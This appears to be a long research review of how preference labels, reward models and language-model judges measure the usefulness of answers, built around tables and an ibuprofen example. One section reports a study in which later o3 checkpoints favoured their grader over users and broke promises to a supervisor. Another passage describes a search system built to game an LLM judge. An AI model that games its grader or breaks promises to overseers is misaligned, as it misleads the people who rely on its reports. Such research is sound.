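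| Language model | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions not answered | Invented details about things that don't exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen, Qwen reward model | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen, Llama reward model | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama, before training | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama, Qwen reward model | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama, Llama reward model | 2% | 98% | 30% |

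The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident details, and language models trained against it invented such details almost every time. They had already done so in most cases before training, so the change was fairly small. The Llama reward model had a larger effect. Language models trained against it mostly stopped answering and explained how to look things up instead, so they invented less but also gave far fewer correct answers.

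A reward model's accuracy on new pairs is a poor predictor of how a language model trained with it will behave. Two reward models can make the same number of mistakes but on different kinds of answers, and training amplifies the mistakes that earn extra reward.

Both reward models gave answers about the same score whether or not they repeated a user's mistaken suggestion, although the gold standard scored the mistaken ones much lower. Training didn't make the language models noticeably more likely to follow such suggestions. If this holds more generally, labels that favour a comforting falsehood would make it more common, but false answers would stay about as common as before if the labels merely ignored correctness.

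Preference training also seems to amplify formatting in larger public models. Wang and colleagues checked three series, Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, at several stages of development. The share of answers with formatting rose by 15 to 24 percentage points during preference training, then stayed flat during later training on tasks with checkable answers. Since the researchers only observed these models, something else about the preference stage could have contributed.

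### Models that respond to their grader

In all these cases, a language model can drift towards high-scoring answers without any concept of a reward model. A more capable model might represent the grader, meaning whatever process scores its work, and act on what it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and looks for it in versions of OpenAI's o3 that were saved at four points during reinforcement learning and had received no safety training.

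Ordinary tests can't easily detect reward-seeking, because when the grader rewards helping users, a model that aims to please the grader behaves like one that aims to help users. The researchers therefore gave the models false beliefs by training one copy of a model on invented articles and memos in which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the code shifted toward the style the grader supposedly preferred, the model was putting the grader's preference ahead of the users'.

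Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than early ones did, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the results changed much less during training. This suggests that the later versions became more responsive to the grader in particular, not just to anything they read.

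The researchers then made the conflict about honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could complete the work only with that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task, and leadership wants honesty | Documents said the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
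| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke the promise at about the higher rate before it read any documents. Documents that said the grader rewards honesty almost eliminated the promise-breaking, even though they also said OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the increase was weak or uncertain on some of them. Højmark and colleagues also had to refine the documents many times before the method worked reliably. When they tried it on a different model they had trained to please users, three of four tests wrongly suggested that the model slightly favoured the grader. The change over o3's training is therefore more trustworthy than any single measurement of which side a model favours.

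The grader in their documents was a program that scores code, not a reward model trained on human preferences, so the experiment doesn't show that preference labels cause reward-seeking. But mistakes in the labels could affect a model with this habit in a new way, through what it believes about its grader. If it believed the grader favoured comforting replies, it might tell the woman with the sore back that she will be fine, even if it had worked out that ibuprofen could damage her kidneys.

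## Can labels be collected that measure usefulness?

Labels can measure usefulness to some extent, but those that come closest usually cost the most to collect. Developers can tell outside judges what the person asking needed, ask people again after they have acted on an answer, or have a language model estimate usefulness from a record of a search. For most of these methods, researchers have evaluated only the labels, not models trained on them.

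### Telling judges what the person needed

An annotator who sees only "Can I take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets?" has to guess the user's circumstances. A chatbot could ask the user for a short note to go with the question. The woman might write that she takes lisinopril and hydrochlorothiazide, has had back pain for two days and knows nothing about classes of drugs. The annotator could then see why the short warning would help her more than the essay, and a web search for the two tablets would show that the reassurance was wrong.

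The person who asked the question should write the note before reading any answers. If the developer writes it, every label depends on the developer's guess. If the woman writes it after reading the reassurance, she may leave out whatever the reassurance didn't address.

Such notes have helped human judges only modestly. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, outsiders saw the task and the search log, but their judgments still matched the searchers' poorly. Assessors can also interpret the same written description differently. Language models may benefit more. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that formal topic descriptions and narratives substantially improve agreement between language models and human assessors.

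Context also takes time to read. *LLM-Driven Usefulness Labeling for IR Evaluation* (Dewan, Liu and Shah, 2025) reports that judging more than 86,000 documents for one TREC collection took over 700 hours and cost about $15,000, or roughly 30 seconds and 17 cents per document. A search assessor can read one description and then judge hundreds of documents, but a preference annotator may need to read a new note for every pair of answers. If reading the note took 15 seconds and comparing the answers took 30, the note would raise the cost of each label by half. Users would also have to let strangers read private information, such as details about their health or money.

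### Rating several qualities separately

Annotators can rate accuracy, clarity and warmth separately, whereas a single vote hides how they weighed these qualities. Suppose they give the warning 4 for accuracy, 3 for clarity and 2 for warmth, and give the reassurance 0, 4 and 4. With equal weights, the warning wins by 3.0 to 2.7. With 20 percent of the weight on accuracy and 40 percent on each of the others, the reassurance wins by 3.2 to 2.8. Someone still has to choose the weights, but other people can see and challenge them.

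The ratings also have to be independent, and in HelpSteer2 they weren't. The same annotators scored helpfulness and correctness, and the two scores were almost interchangeable. A developer could instead ask a pharmacist about accuracy and people without medical training about clarity. That way, one person's good impression of a kind tone wouldn't raise the accuracy score along with the clarity score, but each answer would need at least two judges, one of them a specialist.

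Splitting the judgment into separate criteria doesn't necessarily make a language model more accurate. *TRUE* (Dewan, Liu and Shah, 2025) had a model grade passages using written rules about intent, coverage, specificity, accuracy and usefulness. When search systems were ranked by nDCG on the TREC 2019 queries, the ranking based on these grades had a tau of 0.857 with the human ranking. UMBRELA, an open toolkit that grades passages with a single prompt, reached 0.869. The five-part method often did worse on other metrics too. Its advantage is that people can see which rules a passage was supposed to meet.

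### Asking after people have used the answer

A later rating can capture consequences that nobody could see at first. This is one of the few remedies with evidence from trained models. In simulations by Liang and colleagues, models trained on ratings given after a purchase gave better advice than models trained on immediate ratings.

Those shoppers always found out whether the television had the feature they needed. Medical advice is harder to judge from a single outcome. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 people taking the same tablets as the woman follow the reassurance. Five suffer kidney injuries and the other 95 get pain relief. A week later, 95 percent could honestly report that the answer worked. But if relief counts as 1 point and a kidney injury as −50, the average benefit per person is 0.95 − 2.5, or −1.55 points.

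A thumbs-up button would therefore mislead the developer even if everyone pressed it a week later. The follow-up must record how much the answer helped or harmed each person. It must also reach the people harmed, who may be in hospital or have stopped using the chatbot.

People can usually report only on the answer they followed, so comparing two answers requires many users with similar problems, preferably each assigned one of the answers at random. This is easiest where results arrive quickly. Mozannar and colleagues, for example, could check automatically whether programmers had kept a suggestion for a minute. For slower problems, a developer might follow up with a small sample of users and use their results to check labels that are easier to collect.

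### Repeated questions and a "no preference" option

Showing annotators some pairs twice reveals how often they contradict themselves. In the experiment that repeated judgments after three days, people chose the same side 68 percent of the time. Suppose each person had a settled preference and independently reported it correctly with probability p each time. They would repeat their choice with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 68 percent implies p is 0.8.

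If the mistakes were independent, a majority vote of three judgments by the same person would match their settled preference 90 percent of the time, but would cost three times as much. Repeating only a tenth of the pairs would add 10 percent to the cost and be enough to estimate how noisy a large dataset is, but not to correct each label.

Some people have no preference to report. If the form makes them choose, they may pick the longer answer or the one on the left, and the reward model could learn that habit. A "no preference" option lets them avoid this. Developers can train on such a label by treating it as half a win for each answer:

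loss = −½ ln P − ½ ln(1 − P)

P is the predicted probability that the first answer wins. The loss is lowest when P is one half, so training moves the two rewards closer together.

The option takes almost no effort to add, but tired annotators can use it to avoid thinking. It also needs to be separate from "both are bad", so that two dangerous replies about ibuprofen don't get the same label as two good ones. Neither remedy helps when an annotator consistently rewards the wrong quality.

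### Reward models that keep the spread of opinion

An ordinary reward model gives each answer one number. A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores instead, often as an average μ and a spread σ. One version calculates the probability that answer A beats answer B as:

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ converts its input into a probability using a bell curve. If A's average is 1 point higher and both spreads are 0.5, A should win 92 percent of the time. If A's spread rises to 3 and nothing else changes, A should win 63 percent of the time.

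Suppose everyone would score the warning at 1, while 40 percent of people would give the reassurance 4 and the rest would give it −1. Both replies average 1, so a model that learned only averages would rate them equally. A cautious developer could instead rank answers by a low percentile of their scores. At the tenth percentile, the warning scores 1 and the reassurance −1, so the warning ranks higher.

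A single pair of answers can't reveal this spread, so the model has to learn it from how answers do against different rivals. The reassurance would win 40 percent of comparisons with any rival that everyone scored between −1 and 4, whether the rival was poor or excellent. An answer that everyone thought mediocre would beat the poor rival and lose to the excellent one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this approach on the mixed helpfulness and harm labels. When they scored replies cautiously, the harmful reply to a jailbreak won less often, and the model still predicted helpfulness choices nearly as well. This test, too, scored only existing replies.

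A rule based on the tenth percentile is cautious, but it gives any group larger than a tenth of the annotators something close to a veto, even over a correct answer that they dislike. The method also offers no protection if nearly everyone enjoys the reassurance, because the reassurance will then get high scores with little spread.

### Can a language model judge usefulness from a search log?

Nobody can pay people to study the records of every search, but a language model can read millions of these records. Dewan, Liu and Shah tested six models on two sets of searches in which the searchers had rated the usefulness of the pages they opened. The models received the query, each page's title and summary, its position in the results, and data on clicks and reading time. They also received outside assessors' relevance grades where these were available.

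When a model judged one page at a time, its ratings correlated with the searchers' ratings at 0.38 at most in one dataset and 0.33 in the other. Showing the model the whole session made little difference in the dataset with long sessions but helped more in the one with short sessions, where the highest correlation within queries was 0.48.

The researchers then looked at pages where relevance and usefulness diverged, such as highly relevant pages that the searcher found useless. Correlations for these pages ranged from −0.13 to 0.19, and Dewan, Liu and Shah concluded that the models struggled with such cases. But correlations were also weak, between 0.03 and 0.16, for pages where relevance and usefulness matched. Each group contained only pages with similar usefulness ratings, which makes a high correlation hard to achieve. The test shows that the models missed fine differences in usefulness,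 but not that they had particular trouble when relevance and usefulness diverged.

*Leveraging LLMs to Evaluate Usefulness of Document* (Wang, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a more elaborate method called CLUE. The model receives the searcher's goal, the text of every page they opened for a query, and their behaviour on each page. It first selects the pages to rate 4, then the 3s from what is left, then the 2s, and any remaining pages get a 1. The order of the pages can affect its choices, so the model makes each selection five times with the pages in different orders and takes a majority vote. The researchers also had 31 students think aloud while rating pages, and gave the model the adjectives the students used most, such as "detailed" and "specific", as guidelines.

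Wang, Xuan and colleagues tested CLUE on part of Mao and colleagues' data, which allows a comparison with human outsiders. *LLM-Driven Usefulness Judgment for Web Search Evaluation* (Dewan, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) later used the same data to test the original version of TRUE, which rates usefulness. A reasoning model drafted rules for each level of usefulness from 304 rated examples in another dataset. The researchers merged the drafts by hand, and other models applied the merged rules.

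| Judge | Spearman correlation with searchers | Kappa | Average error on the four-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human outsiders | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.92 |
| Classifier trained on other tasks | 0.31 | 0.16 | 1.01 |
| CLUE, using GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with the whole session | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.99 |
| The same model with TRUE's rules | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.88 |

CLUE was slightly better than the outsiders at putting pages in the right order, but its average error was slightly larger. TRUE's correlation was much higher, but its inputs included the searchers' own satisfaction with the query and the task, which the human outsiders had not seen. Satisfaction closely followed usefulness in Mao and colleagues' data, so it was a strong hint. When Dewan, Gautam and colleagues removed satisfaction from the inputs in a different dataset, the same model's correlation fell from 0.41 to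 0.35. They didn't report that test for the data in the table.

The models in the comparison are also old by the standards of late 2026, and the people they were compared with had never met the searchers. A newer model might do better, but the log limits what any judge can know. For example, twenty seconds on a page might mean that the searcher found the answer at once or gave up.

### Do these labels predict satisfaction better than relevance labels do?

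The researchers also tested CLUE on 9,547 queries from a commercial search engine. They trained a classifier to predict a four-level satisfaction rating from 235 measures of behaviour, then added labels for the top 3, 5 or 10 results. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of each rating's cases that the classifier finds with the share of its predictions of that rating that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

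| Added labels | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, from the company's own model | 0.562 | 0.556 | 0.576 |
| Relevance, from a language model | 0.550 | 0.554 | 0.584 |
| Usefulness, from CLUE | 0.582 | 0.553 | 0.592 |

Behaviour alone scored 0.531. Usefulness labels scored highest at 3 and 10 results but not at 5, and their best score was only 0.008 higher than the best score for relevance labels. Most of the improvement over behaviour alone came from adding any label about the quality of the results.

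The satisfaction ratings came from experts who had studied each search, not from the searchers. Experts and CLUE could both have treated a quick exit as a sign of failure, which would make CLUE's labels look better than they were. In a laboratory dataset with searchers' own satisfaction ratings, CLUE's usefulness labels again predicted satisfaction better than relevance labels. The searchers' own usefulness ratings predicted it far better than either, so a more accurate judge could still improve the predictions a great deal.

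Extra context doesn't always help a model predict a reader's judgments. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four models tried to predict which parts of a personalised research report its reader had disliked. They saw the same papers and highlights as the reader, plus six examples. There were two liked items for each disliked one, so always answering "liked" would be right about two thirds of the time. None of the models did better than that. Readers may have had reasons that weren't in the material the models saw.

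### Can a model's judgment be the standard?

Soboroff objects to using a model's relevance judgments as the answer key, however good the model is. A search engine and a model that grades its results both predict which documents are relevant. If the model's judgments are the answer key, the evaluation measures how closely each system agrees with the model. A system better than the model would lose points for finding relevant documents that the model had wrongly rejected.

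An experiment he published in 2001 shows how this can happen. He replaced TREC's judgments with random ones, treating documents drawn at random from the pool as relevant, and the best systems then looked like the worst. Later work explained that the random labels had in effect rewarded systems for finding the same documents as the others. The best systems scored poorly because they found good documents that the others had missed.

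*LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) made the same argument with newer data. At TREC 2024, labels from UMBRELA and from human assessors ranked 75 systems in nearly the same order, with a tau of 0.89. Among the best 20 systems, tau was only 0.51, so the two rankings ordered about one pair in four differently. People judged only 27 queries, so chance may explain some of the disagreement.

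Clarke's team had also entered a system designed to exploit an LLM judge. It collected documents from 15 searches and ranked them using GPT-4o's own judgments. The system came fifth according to UMBRELA and 28th according to people.

To see what would happen if everyone did something similar, Clarke and Dietz reordered every team's results using UMBRELA's grades. Twelve systems then scored above 0.95 when judged by UMBRELA, but between 0.68 and 0.72 when judged by people. Among the top five, the two rankings disagreed on the order of seven of the ten pairs. This resembles over-optimising a reward model, except that it involved no training.

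A less deliberate bias can have a similar effect. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) found that model judges favoured search systems that also used language models to rank results, and often missed small but real differences between systems. The paper found no sign that the judges favoured text written by AI.

#### Do models judge relevance for the right reasons?

A model could give the right grade based on the wrong passage. Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, tested this on Wikipedia articles in which people had highlighted all the relevant text and nothing else. They gave GPT-4.1-mini six examples and asked it to extract the relevant parts of articles that people had judged relevant.

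Depending on the examples, people had also highlighted 53 to 62 percent of the text the larger model selected, and the model found 67 to 84 percent of what people had highlighted. It did worse when the relevant text was scattered. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, marked more than half of the article in about 81 percent of cases in one collection, so it was almost bound to include the right passage.

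The models also made opposite mistakes about whole articles. Llama accepted at least 90 percent of the relevant articles, but also about 70 percent of the irrelevant ones that search engines had ranked highly. GPT-4.1-mini rejected most of those irrelevant articles, but also 28 to 39 percent of the relevant ones. Two judges with similar overall accuracy could therefore give high scores to quite different systems.

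Saha and colleagues conclude that models can reduce human work but can't replace assessors. The mismatch between the model's highlights and the human ones is weaker evidence about the model's reasons than it appears, because the model highlighted text in a separate task, and the passages it picked may not be what caused its grades. Two people would also highlight somewhat different text, so without a second set of human highlights it is hard to tell how much of the mismatch is due to the model. The models were small, so we can infer little from their error rates about the best judges available in December 2026.

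#### Replies to the objection

In *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, Thomas and Craswell (2023) collected careful feedback from real searchers, chose the model and prompt that agreed best with it, and used them to produce labels in bulk. They report that the model was as accurate as human labellers. Its accuracy changed unpredictably when they paraphrased the prompt, so the searchers' feedback was still essential. According to Balog and colleagues, Microsoft's Bing has used model labels alongside expert ones since late 2022 and regularly checks the model labels against those of trained assessors.

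This partly answers Clarke and Dietz's objection that only people can set the standard, because only people carry out real tasks. An assessor judging a stranger's question isn't carrying out the task either, and human outsiders agreed with searchers no better than CLUE did. The objection therefore supports giving special authority only to the person who had the need.

Another reply is that the judge may have information the search engine lacked. Soboroff himself allows this exception for a model trained on people's judgments of the same topics. Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025) built such judges in *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*. For each topic, they trained a separate small ranking model on one assessor's labels, deliberately making it copy that assessor's view of the topic. With as few as 128 human judgments per topic, these models filled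 in missing labels more reliably than the usual practice of counting unjudged documents as irrelevant. However, a general chatbot answers too many different questions for anyone to collect 128 judgments on each.

A search log also gives the judge information that the search engine didn't have before showing a page, such as how long someone would spend on it. This makes CLUE less circular than a model that is given only the query and the page. But logs cover only pages that people have already opened, so they can't be used to score results from a new system.

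*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) suggests that a judge might also be too expensive to use for ordinary searches, though it could still reorder a few top results. This defence is even weaker in chatbot training, because developers use the judge to change the model's answers.

### Checks and rubrics

A checkable reward replaces someone's opinion of an answer with a test, such as whether a program runs correctly. A rubric does something similar for answers that no program can fully check. A pharmacist might write this one for the ibuprofen question:

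- 5 points for advising against ibuprofen with these two tablets
- 2 points for mentioning the risk to the kidneys
- 2 points for suggesting a pharmacist or a safer painkiller
- minus 4 points for burying the advice in background information

The warning scores 9 and the reassurance 0. The essay mentions the kidneys but hides the advice, so it scores −2. A model can apply the rubric to thousands of answers, whereas a preference label covers only two. The same amount of expert time therefore covers far more answers. People can also dispute the criteria, which is difficult when the only record is that someone preferred answer A.

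The pharmacist has still decided what counts as useful, and someone else might give points for sympathy or for asking about numbness in the legs. Without the rubric's last criterion, an essay with all the right advice on its fourth page would get full marks. The validity of the labels therefore depends on the rubric's author rather than the rater, and the author should ideally check the criteria against what happened to people who followed the answers.

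TRUE's rules show why usefulness is hard to label. To count as very useful, a page should be highly relevant, satisfy the searcher and have an above-average reading time. Long reading may be a good sign on average, but a page that states the baggage limit in its first line is useful because searchers don't have to read further.

Tests can also be incomplete. Wen and colleagues used two easy tests as a reward, which made programs more convincing but hardly more correct.

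### Which remedies have improved a trained model?

The evidence is clearest for ratings given once the consequences are known, which Liang and colleagues tested, and for accurate checks, such as the reward for truly correct answers in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Both improved the answers of small models.

Model judges have improved search results without any training. When Clarke and Dietz reordered the teams' results by UMBRELA's grades, the systems generally scored higher with human assessors too. A model's judgments can therefore help find better answers even if they don't measure quality well.

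The evidence here on written needs, separate ratings, repeated questions and "no preference" options concerns the labels or the judging process. CLUE improved a classifier that predicts satisfaction, not a search engine. Dewan, Gautam and colleagues left tests of ranking to future work. Distributional reward models have scored existing answers more cautiously.

A fair test would spend the same amount on each kind of label. A developer could spend $15,000 on quick votes and $15,000 on a much smaller number of follow-up reports, then train one copy of the same chatbot on each set. People with real questions would be randomly assigned to one of the copies, and researchers would compare how they fared. The copy trained on quick votes might still do better if the errors in those votes were mostly random.
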